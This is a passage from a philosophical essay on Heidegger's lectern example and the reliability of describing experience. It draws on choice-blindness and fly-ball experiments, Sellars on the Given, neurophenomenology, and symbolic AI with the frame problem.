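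Heidegger says he saw the lectern "in one fell swoop". He saw that it was a bit too high for him, and that somebody had left a book on it, which annoyed him. He did not see brown surfaces meeting at right angles, or a large box with a smaller one on top. Nor did he recognise the surfaces first as a box, then as a desk and finally as a lectern, with the word "lectern" added at the end like a label (GA 56/57, 71).

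A list of the lectern's surfaces and colours would not include "too high", because the lectern is too high only for a person of a certain size who has to speak from it. The students had no reason to see it that way, and saw it as the place from which Heidegger was going to address them. The two descriptions differ because he and the students came to do different things, and neither is a mistake.

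Heidegger then imagines other people looking at the lectern. A farmer from deep in the Black Forest, he says, would see "the place for the teacher". His last example is a man from Senegal who has never known a lecture hall, whom he describes in the racial clichés of the time as someone who might suspect magic or look for shelter from arrows. Heidegger thinks that even this man would not see bare colours and surfaces. He would see something that he "does not know what to make of", and its strangeness would itself be a meaning. Heidegger says that this strangeness and the familiar meaning of the lectern are "in their essence absolutely identical" (GA 56/57, 72).

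Heidegger exaggerates in calling the two experiences identical, though he is right that a person can be puzzled about what a thing is for only if they expect things to be for something. His later example of the foreign language, in which we hear unknown words and not mere tones, has the same form. But the Senegalese visitor is very weak evidence, because Heidegger made him up. Heidegger could report how the lectern looked to him, and his students could check this against their own experience, but nobody in the room could check what a stranger would have seen. He needs the stranger to claim that his propositions hold for everyone.

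He sums up the example in the phrase "it worlds" (*es weltet*). The lectern belongs with the blackboard, the notebooks, the caretaker, the student fraternities and the trams outside, and people see it from within this setting. Cerbone explains the odd verb by inventing another, "it Englishes". When a person asks for the salt in English, asking for the salt and speaking English are one act. The whole language is present in the request, but not as an extra word. Similarly, the world is not another thing that a person sees besides the lectern.

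### How theory drains experience

Heidegger believes that theory removes this worldly character step by step, a process he calls "de-vivification" (*Ent-leben*). In his example, the lectern is brown, brown is a colour, and a colour is a sense datum that results from physical and physiological processes. The physical cause is a certain number of waves in the ether, as earlier physicists had supposed, and the waves obey simple laws (GA 56/57, 113). Every step may be correct, but each is further from what the lecturer saw when he came in.

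Sense data, which many philosophers regarded as immediately given, come fairly late in this series. Heidegger is wary even of the word "given" because it already suggests an object placed in front of a spectator.

Two other examples show that description can lose more than the usefulness of furniture. When a hiker arrives in Freiburg and asks for the shortest way to the cathedral, Heidegger says, the nearness that matters to the hiker is not a quantity. To an astronomer, the sunrise is a process in nature that runs its course in front of him and leaves him indifferent. In Sophocles' *Antigone*, the old men of Thebes greet the sun on the first morning after their city has beaten off an attack. Heidegger calls what they live through an "event" (*Ereignis*), meaning that, unlike a process, it belongs to their own lives.

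Heidegger objects to philosophers who begin with the astronomer's sunrise and then wonder how to add the joy of the Thebans, but he never says that the astronomer is wrong.

### Understanding that goes along with experience

Natorp could agree with most of this and ask how Heidegger knows it. Heidegger accepts that in reflection we no longer live our experiences but look at them, and that reflection, in Natorp's phrase, "stills the stream". He thinks Natorp is right about Husserl's method. But he rejects the assumptions that we can grasp an experience only by looking at it from outside and that all language classifies.

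Heidegger opposes the assumption about looking from outside with what he calls *hermeneutic intuition*, a kind of understanding that accompanies an experience and makes explicit what the person already understands in having it. The lecturer who finds the lectern too high can say "it's too high for me" without inspecting a mental state, because the words draw on his familiarity with his own situation. Heidegger calls this attitude a "sympathy with life" (GA 56/57, 110).

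Someone driving slowly down a street, if asked what she is doing, can say at once that she is looking for a place to park, without observing her behaviour or consulting her memory. The English philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe made this kind of knowledge famous in *Intention* (1957), calling it "knowledge without observation". Natorp's account excludes it, because he holds that people can know their own actions only as objects.

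Heidegger's reply about language is more technical. Natorp treats general words as naming wider and wider classes. Cazzanelli illustrates this with the 2015 photograph of a dress whose colours people disagreed about online. The dress is white and gold, white is a colour, colour is a sensible quality, and so on up to light and photons, until one can say only that a photon is "something". On this view, "something" is the emptiest word and the furthest from life.

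Heidegger points out that "something" is not a step in the series of increasingly general classes. "Is a colour" applies to white but not to the dress or the photon, so it has a fixed place in that series. "Is something" applies equally to the photon, the colour, the dress and the lectern, and nobody has to work up through the narrower classes to use it. Following Husserl, he distinguishes *generalising*, which puts a thing into a wider class, from *formalising*, which leaves its class entirely open. A person can call the lectern "something" while using it. So at least one general expression does not bring in theory, although Natorp thought they all did.

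This distinction led Heidegger to the *formal indication*. A formally indicating concept directs people to something in their own experience and leaves them to fill in the content. When Heidegger told the students in the lectern exercise to think of "your place", the words described no particular seat, and each student had to supply a different one. "Dasein" is meant to work in a similar way, since it directs readers to their own existence without describing it. Heidegger says in *Being and Time* that readers should take the word "I" as a non-committal formal indicator, because the person it indicates may sometimes turn out to be the opposite of what the word suggests (SZ 116).

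If a concept fixes no content, it is hard to see how a description that uses it could be false. "Your place," for example, cannot misdescribe anyone's seat. But "Nobody sees brown surfaces first" is a definite claim about everyone, and it can be false. Heidegger therefore needs indications and also ordinary descriptive statements, to which Natorp's objection about language still applies.

### Has Heidegger escaped, or renamed reflection?

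Masís thinks that Heidegger overcomes the objections and takes phenomenology in a wholly new direction, but the lectures leave some room for doubt. Heidegger tells his students that as soon as he speaks of two of his experiences, he has turned them into objects, since "the one and the other" are each a something (GA 56/57, 76). Yet he continues to compare experiences for the rest of the course.

The driver's answer is part of what she is doing, and she could give it without slowing down. But a philosopher who says that the lectern came before the brown surfaces has stopped, recalled how he entered the room, considered another account and rejected it. That is reflection in the ordinary sense, even if it is gentler than Natorp feared. In *Paths towards philosophy*, Kustassoo (2018) asks whether philosophy in these lectures is purely pre-theoretical or a theoretical clarification that starts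 from something pre-theoretical, and finds that Heidegger opened both paths. The second describes what Heidegger does with the lectern much better.

He also found it harder to go along with life than he had expected. By the winter of 1921–22 he was teaching that life tends to cover itself up and to interpret itself in terms of the things it deals with. In *Being and Time* he says that his analysis constantly does violence to the everyday interpretation (SZ 311). But if people's ordinary understanding of themselves is misleading, a description that only follows that understanding will be misleading too. The philosopher needs enough distance to correct it, and Heidegger had objected to that distance in Husserl.

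Husserl himself admits in the *Cartesian Meditations* that reflection alters the original experience. He thinks its task is to help an experience that is still mute to express its own sense. Someone may realise only at the end of a long lecture that her chair has been hurting her for an hour. Noticing this changes her experience, since she now shifts about and thinks of little else, but she is right that it was hurting. An account can therefore change an experience and still be true of it, which is why it matters that Zahavi (2003), in *How to investigate subjectivity*, asks whether reflection changes experiences *radically*.

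Neither objection rules out phenomenology. Natorp shows that describing an experience affects it, but not that the description must therefore be false. Heidegger shows that not all self-understanding is inspection and not all words classify, which removes Natorp's reasons for thinking that distortion is inevitable. But neither philosopher provides a way to tell a faithful description from a distorted one.

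### Experiments on self-report

Psychologists have studied how often people's accounts of their own minds are wrong. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. When asked why, none mentioned its position.

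In 2005 the psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, with colleagues at Lund University in Sweden, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. Each person made fifteen choices and had to explain six of them while looking again at the chosen photograph. In three of the six, the experimenter had used a card trick to swap it for the one they had rejected. People noticed 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, or 26 per cent counting suspicions they voiced later. The second figure fell to 20 per cent when the researchers excluded all trials after a person's first detection, since someone who has caught one swap looks out for the next. In the remaining cases, people explained why they had preferred a face that they had turned down seconds earlier. Some mentioned features that only the rejected woman had, such as earrings. The researchers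 called this *choice blindness*.

When the team repeated the experiment with 80 people, participants detected 27.5 per cent of the swaps. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) also compared people's explanations of their real and swapped choices, and found that the language hardly differed. They take this to suggest that people may make up their explanations of real choices as well. The similarity is suggestive, but it does not show this, because a made-up explanation can sound exactly like an accurate one.

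In a thesis at Lund, Vogel reports that people overlook false feedback about their choices even when the experimenter has told them to look out for it, so the effect does not depend on deception.

### An interview that helps people remember

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings*, thought the participants had failed because nobody had helped them attend to their experience. They repeated the experiment with thirty students and the same kind of photographs, and let the students take as long as they wanted to choose. Each student again had three swapped photographs to explain. For two of them, the experimenter simply asked for the reason. For the third, the photograph stayed face down during an interview of 17 to 45 minutes.

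The interviewer asked the student to go back to the moment of choosing, to hear his voice again and see the pictures as they had looked. He then asked which face the student had looked at first, how the student had looked at it, and what had happened just before the student pointed. He never asked "why", because that question invites people to justify themselves. The students began to describe what they had done, such as zooming in on a mouth, or keeping one face in mind and laying it over the other "like a tracing", and then turned the photograph over.

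| Swapped photographs | With interview (25) | Without interview (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed at once | 8 | 5 |
| Identified clearly and unprompted afterwards | 9 | 4 |
| Identified less clearly | 3 | 7 |
| Not noticed | 5 | 32 |

Students detected 80 per cent of the swaps after an interview and 33 per cent without one. These figures include the weakest kind of detection, in which students said they had noticed nothing but then picked out the right photograph. Without those cases the contrast is sharper, with 17 of 25 swaps detected after an interview and 9 of 48 without one.

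The effect is large, but the design leaves its cause uncertain. The experimenter who swapped the photographs also conducted the interviews, so he knew the face on the table was the wrong one. Petitmengin and colleagues reply that the transcripts contain no hints about the faces, but the experimenter's manner could still have given a hint when the student turned the picture over. A student who has spent half an hour recalling a face may also remember it better, whatever the questions were. A fairer comparison would give other students half an hour to recall the faces without asking how they had chosen.

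Even if the interview deserves the credit, it improved memory for a face. Researchers can easily check whether someone recognises the face they chose, but nobody could check whether the student really laid one face over the other like a tracing, which is the kind of claim Nisbett and Wilson had doubted.

### Do these results touch Heidegger?

In 1919 Heidegger insisted that when he attends to seeing the lectern he finds nothing psychic, only the lectern, which is too high and has a book on it. He was not describing inner states or asking people for the causes of their choices. The interviews lead students away from the object and toward themselves. Verbs with "I" were about twice as common in the interviews as in the students' explanations of choices they were not interviewed about, and those explanations were mainly about the woman in the picture. For Heidegger, those explanations would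 be closer to ordinary experience, which in this case is about the face.

Without an interview the students also missed two-thirds of the swaps. Someone who holds the wrong photograph and says "she has a nice smile" may be right about the smile, but is wrong to think that this is the woman they chose and that the smile is the reason. The experiments count against people's claims about their reasons and about what happened a moment ago, but not against their descriptions of what is in front of them now. Most of what Heidegger says about the lectern is description of this kind, which his students could check by looking up.

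Heidegger's claim that he did not see the surfaces *first* is different, because it concerns the order of events in a moment that has already passed. People evidently remember such moments poorly, so on this question the experiments with briefly flashed photographs are better evidence than anyone's report, including his.

Later work on choice blindness raises Natorp's worry in a form he did not foresee. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) found that the swaps made people more likely to choose faces they had first rejected. In 2018 Thomas Strandberg and colleagues secretly reversed some of people's answers to political questions. People's attitudes shifted towards the false answers and were still different a week later, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had been asked to argue for those answers. On another reading of choice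 blindness, these people are right about their preferences, because accepting the swap has changed them. Either way, giving an account of an attitude can change that attitude.

Something similar could happen in a philosophy class. Students who spend a semester learning to say that they see lecterns rather than brown surfaces may end up with experiences that fit the description. Their agreement with Heidegger, and that of his readers, would then be weaker evidence than it seems.

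Heidegger's account of the hammer is the most vulnerable to this problem. A carpenter cannot check whether he notices the hammer while he is absorbed in the work, because checking would end the absorption. He can only report afterwards that he did not notice it, and such reports are unreliable. The experiments with the faulty computer mouse, despite their defects, are better evidence for this claim than the carpenter's report.

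## Can everyday experience be the foundation of a theory of cognition?

People sometimes misreport their own experience, but how much this matters for a theory of cognition depends on what a foundation is supposed to do. Everyday experience could serve as one in at least four ways:

1. It could be evidence that justifies beliefs, as testimony can justify a verdict.
2. It could be a condition that makes knowing possible, as speaking a language makes it possible to tell a joke.
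3. A description of it could fix what a theory has to explain, as the movements of the planets across the night sky fixed what astronomers had to explain.
4. It could reveal how cognition works, as opening a clock reveals how it keeps time.

Heidegger argues mainly that familiarity with a world is a condition of knowing. Some of his followers, especially Dreyfus, also use descriptions of experience to explain how cognition works.

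### Evidence that needs no support

A woman infers from the wet street that it rained, and she believes the street is wet because it looks wet. Many empiricist philosophers thought that such chains of reasons had to end in something that supports other beliefs without needing support itself. Their usual candidate was a sense datum, such as a patch of colour in a person's view. They thought the woman could be wrong about the street, but hardly about the shiny grey patch she sees.

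Wilfrid Sellars, in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), calls this the Myth of the Given. He sets out three claims that defenders of sense data wanted to hold together:

- A. Anyone who senses a red patch knows, without inferring it, that the patch is red.
- B. Nobody has to learn to sense red patches.
- C. People have to learn to know that a thing is red, or square, or anything else.

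Sellars considers three claims that cannot all be true: (A) sensing red is a way of knowing that something is red, (B) the ability to have sensations is not learned, and (C) the ability to know that something is red is learned. If A and B are true, a newborn baby knows facts about colours without having learned anything, so C is false. Rejecting B means that people must learn to sense red, though they don't have to learn to feel an itch. Rejecting C means that people can classify things from birth, which empiricists deny. Sellars rejects A. Babies have sensations, and adults may need sensations to see that an apple is red, but having a sensation is not yet knowing anything. A sensation therefore cannot be the piece of knowledge that justifies all the others.

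Sellars then explains what it takes to see that something is green. He imagines a shop assistant who calls a tie green under the new electric light. A neighbour takes it into the daylight, where they see that it is blue. To know by looking that a tie is green, the assistant has to know which lighting to trust. Sellars argues that, in general, a person's "This is green" expresses knowledge only if they know that such remarks reliably indicate green things in normal conditions. For Sellars, to call a state knowledge is to place it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say.

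This seems to start a regress, because a person could learn that their reports are reliable only by observing many cases, and each observation would need the same background. Sellars replies that someone can now remember that green things were present when they said "green" as a child, even though they did not know it at the time. The American philosopher William Alston, among others, objected that Sellars demands too much. A three-year-old who has never thought about the reliability of her reports can surely see that there is a dog in the kitchen. This is a good objection to Sellars's own account of observation, but it does not affect the conflict between A, B and C.

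Heidegger denies that anyone starts from uninterpreted data, so he could not supply the given that Sellars attacks, and he did not claim to. Courtine's *Réduction, construction, destruction* (2009) quotes him asking his students in 1919–20 what "given" means, "this magic word" of phenomenology. According to a student's notes from the same lectures, he said that the domain in which philosophy originates is never given to us and that we must always grasp it afresh.

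Heidegger and Sellars disagree about what an observation depends on. Heidegger would point to familiarity with doors and ties, most of which is practical. Sellars considers the suggestion that observing takes a lot of know-how and says it misses his point, because the observer must know general *facts*. If Sellars is right, a person could be at home among doors and still not know that this is a door. Heidegger could accept this, since he uses "knowing" for something narrower than being at home.

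### Is familiarity a new Given?

Sellars noticed that many critics of sense data transfer the special status of sense data to something else, such as physical objects. Heidegger might seem to transfer it to meaning. In his lecture about the lectern, as Cerbone quotes it, he says that the meaningful is primary and is "immediately given to me without any mental detours".

Sellars describes the Given as facts that a person can know without knowing any others, and that serve as the final authority for every other claim. Familiarity with a world does not fit this description, because a child acquires it slowly and each part depends on others. Being familiar with hammers, for example, involves being familiar with nails and boards. This familiarity is immediate, but in a sense that does not make it Given. A fluent reader understands a road sign without any intermediate step, but only because of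 years of schooling.

Familiarity does not justify beliefs either. To someone who grew up with the superstition, a black cat crossing the road immediately looks like a bad omen. This explains the person's fear, but it is no evidence that anything bad will happen. A defender of Heidegger can correctly say that he never offered familiarity as evidence, but Heidegger then needs some other account of how people tell a good understanding from a bad one. Westerlund finds that *Being and Time* lacks one. On Westerlund's reading, Heidegger tries to supply it in his later work by showing how a historical world can "give itself as a binding destiny". If people must accept a world simply because they inherited it, that world has the authority that Sellars denied to sense data. Heidegger's account of hammers and doors does not require this later step.

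Sellars accepts that observations support theories, but he argues that observations also rest, in another respect, on general knowledge. He thinks the picture of a building on its foundations hides this second dependence. In his view, science is rational because it corrects itself and can question any claim, "though not all at once". Everyday experience could contribute to this process by providing claims that researchers take seriously and sometimes reject.

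### A condition that makes knowing possible

A nurse looks at a thermometer and learns that a patient has a fever. Someone who knew nothing of thermometers, bodies or illness would see only a silver line or some figures. The nurse also needs oxygen, but oxygen only keeps her going, whereas her familiarity with hospitals is part of what makes the line or figures a temperature reading. When Heidegger says that knowing depends on being-in-the-world, he means that it depends on it in the way the reading depends on her familiarity.

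If the claim is true, a theory of human knowledge that leaves familiarity out is incomplete. Explaining someone's familiarity as a collection of facts they have learned would also be circular if they could learn those facts only by already being familiar with things.

The second consequence rules out explaining familiarity by things the person already knows, but not by processes in the brain, which the person need not know about. For example, a child can't learn a first language by reading a grammar book, because reading requires knowing a language. But something in the child's brain makes learning possible, and linguists can study what it is and whether it follows rules.

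Stroud objected that arguments of this type show only how we have to think, not how things are. The objection matters less here than in the dispute with the sceptic, because a theory of cognition is about how people think. The harder problem is to show that familiarity is necessary at all. A philosopher can find it in every case examined without showing that it has to be there. Similarly, someone who had met only European languages might conclude that every language has to mark tense on its verbs, but Mandarin does not.

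It is also unclear who the claim covers. Kant said that space is a condition of experience for human beings and left open whether other thinking beings might perceive differently. Heidegger's claim covers Dasein, which he defines without mentioning human biology. In lectures of 1929–30, he called the stone worldless and the animal "poor in world", and reserved "world-forming" for human beings. One of his examples was a bee that, when an experimenter cuts off its abdomen as it drinks honey, goes on drinking while the honey runs out behind it. Heidegger concluded that the bee is absorbed in its food but does not take the honey *as* something present.

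Bees find their way home over kilometres and signal to other bees where the flowers are. Cognitive scientists call this cognition, but Heidegger held that bees have no world in the full sense. So having a world in that sense cannot be a condition of all cognition.

A similar choice arises with machines. A chess program finds better moves than any grandmaster, although nothing is at stake for it. If only a being with a world can "know" something by definition, then the program does not know the best move, but nothing follows about what it can achieve. If "knowing" means reliably getting things right, then one needs an argument that nothing without a world could do so, and a description of human experience, however accurate, does not provide one.

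### What a theory has to explain

Heidegger is more convincing when he describes what a theory of cognition has to explain. A theory of vision that explained only how people detect edges and colours would leave out the ordinary fact that people see doors, and see at once that one of them is open. A theory of hearing that explained only pitch and loudness would not explain why people hear a motorcycle.

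A theory of cognition has to account for such descriptions, but they do not determine which theory is right. From night to night, Mars usually drifts in one direction against the stars, but every couple of years it seems to stop, go backwards for some weeks and then resume its course. Ptolemy explained this by giving Mars a path with loops in it. Copernicus explained it by the motion of the earth, which overtakes Mars on a smaller orbit, so that Mars never goes backwards. Both accepted the description of how Mars appears to move. Similarly, a theory of vision can accept that people see doors without first noticing brown shapes, and still start from edges that nobody notices.

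### From "I experience no calculation" to "there is none"

Dennett distinguished personal-level from subpersonal explanations in *Content and Consciousness* (1969). If someone touches a stove and pulls her hand away, saying that she did it because it hurt is a *personal-level* explanation, which is about the person and what she feels, wants and does. An account of the nerves that carry the signal and the muscles that contract is *subpersonal*, because it is about parts of her, none of which is in pain. Both explanations can be true of the same action.

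Heidegger's descriptions belong to the personal level. Dreyfus moves from this level to the subpersonal one when he discusses skilled action. He says that people who are coping well need neither a mental representation of their goal nor any "subagential problem solving", and adds that they *experience* acting as a steady flow. But a steady flow of experience is compatible with a great deal of problem solving that the person never notices. A film looks continuous although the projector shows separate still pictures, and nobody sees a hole at the blind spot in each eye, where there are no receptors.

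In 1998, Luiz Pessoa, Evan Thompson and Alva Noë rejected what they called "analytic isomorphism", the assumption that an experience and the brain process behind it must share a form. Thompson is a leading defender of phenomenology in cognitive science, so the criticism does not come only from phenomenology's opponents.

Dreyfus supports his case with brain research as well as experience. As evidence that the brain works without representations, he cites the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who recorded electrical activity in the part of a rabbit's brain that deals with smell. According to Freeman, every neuron there takes part in recognising each smell, and learning a new smell alters the patterns for all the old ones. Dreyfus infers that the brain stores no representation of a carrot. Yet Freeman also says that a pattern "expresses the nature of the class and its significance for the subject",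 which is close to what many people mean by a representation. Even if Dreyfus is right, this evidence comes from recordings of rabbits' brains, not from the experience of coping.

### Catching a fly ball

A baseball outfielder runs to where a fly ball will land without feeling any calculation. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote that someone who catches a ball behaves as if he had solved a set of differential equations, and supposed that something equivalent goes on below awareness. A reader of Dreyfus might infer that nothing of the sort goes on. Both theories fit the fielder's skill and how it feels to use it, so that evidence alone cannot establish either one.

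If Dawkins is right, the brain predicts the landing point from the early part of the flight, using something like the laws of motion. The physicist Seville Chapman proposed a different method in 1968. Let α be the angle by which the fielder has to look up to see the ball. If the ball flies straight towards the fielder, without air resistance, and the fielder closes the distance at a steady rate so as to arrive just in time, then

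tan α = (gT / 2D) · t

where *t* is the time since the hit, *T* is the whole time in the air, *D* is the distance between ball and fielder at the start, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For any one hit, *g*, *T* and *D* are fixed, so tan α grows at a constant rate. With a distance of 60 metres and a flight of four seconds, it grows by about 0.33 every second. The fielder looks up at 18 degrees after one second, 33 after two and 44 after three, although the ball has been falling since the two-second mark.

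If the growth of tan α speeds up, the ball will land behind the fielder, and if it slows down, the ball will land in front. So a fielder can make the catch by running backwards or forwards to keep the growth steady, without knowing where the ball will land. Psychologists call this *optical acceleration cancellation*.

McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser (1995), in *How Baseball Outfielders Determine Where to Run to Catch Fly Balls*, doubted that people judge accelerations well enough to follow Chapman's rule. They proposed that fielders run so that the ball seems to rise along a straight line against the background. In one experiment, they filmed two students from a tower and analysed 28 running paths. Of these, 71 per cent curved significantly, and only 3 per cent had the constant speed they expected from Chapman's rule. In a second experiment, two students carried a camera on the shoulder while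 they ran. In a typical catch, a straight line accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in the ball's apparent path. But tan α also grew almost perfectly steadily, as Chapman's rule requires, so these recordings did not distinguish well between the two rules.

Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren (2009) tested competing theories of how fielders catch fly balls by using virtual balls, some of which followed physically impossible paths. Twelve varsity baseball and softball players wore head-mounted displays and chased the balls around a room about twelve metres square (Brown University, 2010). All the theories predict similar running on normal flights, but on an impossible one a fielder who relies on the laws of motion should go to the wrong place. The players ran as Chapman's rule predicts. The Los Angeles Times (2010) quotes the researchers' conclusion that vision guides the movement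 "without requiring an internal model of the ball's trajectory". Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2015) also report that fielders cancel optical acceleration even when they chase pop-ups, high balls whose paths can be far from a parabola.

In *The predictive outfielder*, Aguado and López-Moliner (2025) found evidence for prediction by changing the simulated gravity by ten per cent in either direction. They compared Chapman's rule, extended to sideways movement, with a model that keeps predicting where and when the ball will land from what the fielder sees, the size of the ball and the strength of gravity. Eleven people's running paths shifted with gravity, and only the predictive model reproduced the shift, even after the researchers gave Chapman's rule extra adjustable parameters. They add that the two models make almost the same predictions under normal gravity, as in Fink's experiment, which had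 seemed to count against prediction.

This result is not final either, because the task may have encouraged prediction. The ball vanished for the last tenth of its flight, and participants had to go where they thought it would land and press a button when it arrived. The review *Computational elements of natural vision* describes another possibility, a model that treats catching as a problem of control under uncertainty. According to Aguado and López-Moliner, the simulated catcher switches between following the ball and predicting where it will go, depending on how long the flight lasts and how well the catcher can see.

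Fielders could not have settled how they know where to run by describing what they do. Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, asked eighteen people who thought themselves good at ball games how they know whether to run forwards or back. Only one mentioned the angle of gaze, a physics student who worked it out on the spot. Some said "experience". Others said they look for the highest point of the flight, which someone facing an approaching ball cannot see.

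In another experiment, nine students caught balls while paying attention to their gaze, and then chose the best of seven descriptions of how it had moved. Video of each student making a catch at eye level showed the gaze rising throughout, more and more slowly. One student chose that description. Six said their gaze had gone up and then stayed level, and two said it had dropped sharply at the end. Eight students were thus wrong about which way they had just been looking, rather than about how their brains worked, so even a description of what a theory has to explain may need checking.

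If Chapman's rule turns out to be correct, Dreyfus would be right that the fielder needs no inner picture of the ball's future path. But the fielder's nervous system would still have to register whether the growth of tan α is speeding up, and it could get this wrong. A state that can be wrong in this way may well be a representation. The experiments tested for a model of the trajectory, which is only one kind of representation.

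### Using experience as a constraint

Even if experience alone cannot reveal mechanisms, researchers can still use it to decide what to look for and how to sort what they find. The Chilean biologist Francisco Varela proposed a programme of this kind in 1996 and called it *neurophenomenology*. He wanted people to learn to observe and describe their experience with discipline, so that their descriptions and brain research could constrain and correct each other.

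Antoine Lutz, Varela and colleagues tried this in 2002 with four people. Each looked at a field of random dots, which after some seconds changed so that a three-dimensional shape could emerge. They pressed a button when they saw the shape, then briefly described the moments before it, using categories they had worked out themselves during training. Sometimes they had felt steadily ready, sometimes ready only with effort or in a scattered way, and sometimes the shape had interrupted another thought.

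The researchers sorted recordings of the brain's electrical activity by these categories. Before the shape appeared, activity at the front of the head was synchronised in a stable pattern when people reported steady readiness, but not when they reported being unprepared. People also responded faster when they reported being ready. An ordinary analysis would have averaged all the trials and treated these differences as noise.

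The response times are an independent check on the reports, so this study is better evidence than the reports alone would be. But four people is a small sample, and a simple question such as "Were you paying attention?" might have sorted the trials nearly as well. The experiment shows that trained reports can guide an analysis of brain activity, but it doesn't show that they reveal how the brain recognises a shape.

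The philosopher Shaun Gallagher suggested using phenomenology earlier, in the design of the experiment, so that participants need no training. He called this *front-loading*. One of his examples is the difference between the sense that I am causing a movement and the sense that my body is moving. When somebody pushes my arm, I sense that my arm is moving but not that I am moving it. Chlöé Farrer and Chris Frith (2002) asked people in a brain scanner to move a joystick while they watched a circle travel along a path. Sometimes they steered the circle, and sometimes they knew that the experimenter was steering it. They moved their hand in both cases, so only the sense of being in control changed. The anterior insula was more active when they were in control, and a region in the parietal lobe was more active when the experimenter was.

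The faulty-mouse experiments were also front-loaded, since their design relied on Heidegger's distinction between a working tool and a failing one. A phenomenological distinction can fail such a test if researchers find no difference where it predicts one. If they do find a difference, it may have another cause, as it may have in the mouse experiments.

Dennett thinks science needs no special access to experience. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991) he describes a method called *heterophenomenology*, the phenomenology of someone else. Researchers record what a person says, work out what the person believes about their own experience, and take no position on whether those beliefs are true. He compares them to anthropologists studying a tribe that believes in a forest god. The anthropologists can describe the god in detail from the believers' accounts without believing in him. They then look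 for what explains the belief, which may or may not be a real man in the forest.

The students who misdescribed their gaze show the advantage of Dennett's method. Reed and colleagues could treat "up and then level" as a fact about what the students believed, compare it with the video, and ask why people form that belief. Lutz's experiment also fits the method, because the analysis needs only the fact that people *said* they were ready. The remaining disagreement is about whether an experience can differ from everything a person believes about it. Dennett says that any experiences a person does not believe she has are as inaccessible to her as to anyone else. The listener whose chair hurt for an hour before she noticed seems to be a counterexample, although Dennett could say that she only then came to believe it had been hurting.

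Heidegger would probably have accepted heterophenomenology's neutrality about inner states, since he did not think he was reporting any, but he would have objected to the idea that the researcher is an outside observer. To transcribe a participant's sounds as "I was ready", the researcher has to know the language and what it is to get ready for something. Dennett agrees that recording reports requires interpretation, and says that researchers have to treat participants as people with beliefs and desires. So heterophenomenology depends on a familiarity that researchers share with the people they study, though this familiarity gives neither of them authority about how their brains work.

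## Does Heidegger's view refute the idea that thinking is computation over symbols?

People rely on a lot of unstated background to interpret each other's words. From the 1950s to the 1980s, most artificial intelligence (AI) researchers expected to write this background down as facts and rules that a computer could apply, an approach known as symbolic AI. Dreyfus used Heidegger's ideas to argue that symbolic AI would fail, and that its failure would also count against the theory that human thinking is computation over symbols.

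### Thinking as symbol manipulation

Newell and Simon's *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976) gave the theory its best-known form. It defines a *physical symbol system* as a machine that joins physical patterns, called symbols, into expressions, and that can create, change, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the machine can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it.

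Newell and Simon hypothesise that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to be intelligent. They compare the hypothesis to the germ theory of disease and say that it could be false.

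Suppose a program stores three facts:

- Jack is having a birthday party.
- Jane is a guest at Jack's party.
- Jack has a kite.

It also stores the rule that if X is a guest at Y's birthday party and Y already has a Z, then X should not give Y a Z. The program matches X with Jane, Y with Jack and Z with a kite, and adds the expression "Jane should not give Jack a kite". The process depends only on the shapes of the symbols, so it would run the same way if "Q17" replaced "kite" throughout. According to Newell and Simon, a child who works out that Jack won't want a kite is doing the same kind of thing.

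Children know far more than this about parties. Marvin Minsky, who led the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought that researchers had been storing knowledge in pieces that were too small. In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, Minsky (1974) proposed the *frame*, a data structure for a typical situation. Its slots hold the details, and most contain a default value that the program uses until it receives other information. His frame for an American birthday party includes best clothes, a gift-wrapped present, balloons, and a cake with candles. It also includes the questions that an invitation raises, such as whether the host will like the present and where to get the money for it.

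Minsky applies this frame to a short story. Jane is invited to Jack's party and wonders if he would like a kite. She shakes her piggy bank, but it makes no sound. The story does not mention a present or a lack of money, but readers immediately understand both. A program with the party frame could fill the slot for the present with the kite and connect the piggy bank with the question about money. This resembles Heidegger's fore-structure, since readers bring to the story most of what they need to understand it. Dreyfus points out that Husserl had already described such a structure of fixed features and expected details, and had called it a frame.

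### The frame problem

The *frame problem* is older than Minsky's frames and is a different matter. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described it in 1969, when they were trying to state in logic what happens when someone acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with two actions, painting and moving:

1. After someone paints a thing a certain colour, it has that colour.
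2. After someone moves a thing to a certain place, it is in that place.

Suppose a red chair is in the house, and someone paints it blue and then carries it into the garden. Anyone would conclude that there is now a blue chair in the garden. From the two statements, however, it follows only that the chair is in the garden, because neither of them rules out that moving a chair changes its colour. So the programmer has to add two more:

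3. Moving a thing leaves its colour as it was.
4. Painting a thing leaves it where it was.

Statements like these are called frame axioms. If each action changes one property, M actions and N properties require M × (N − 1) of them. Two actions and two properties require only two, but 100 actions and 50 properties require 4,900, in addition to the 100 statements describing what the actions change.

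The obvious remedy is a general rule that things stay as they are unless there is reason to think otherwise. Classical logic cannot express this rule, because a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. If we learn that the chair fell into a pot of paint on the way to the garden, we have to withdraw the conclusion that it is still blue. Researchers therefore developed logics that allow this, but these had problems too. In an example Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published in 1987, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a person. We expect the person to die. But the rule fits equally well with a story in which the gun mysteriously unloads itself during the wait and the person survives, since that story also contains only one departure from things staying as they are.

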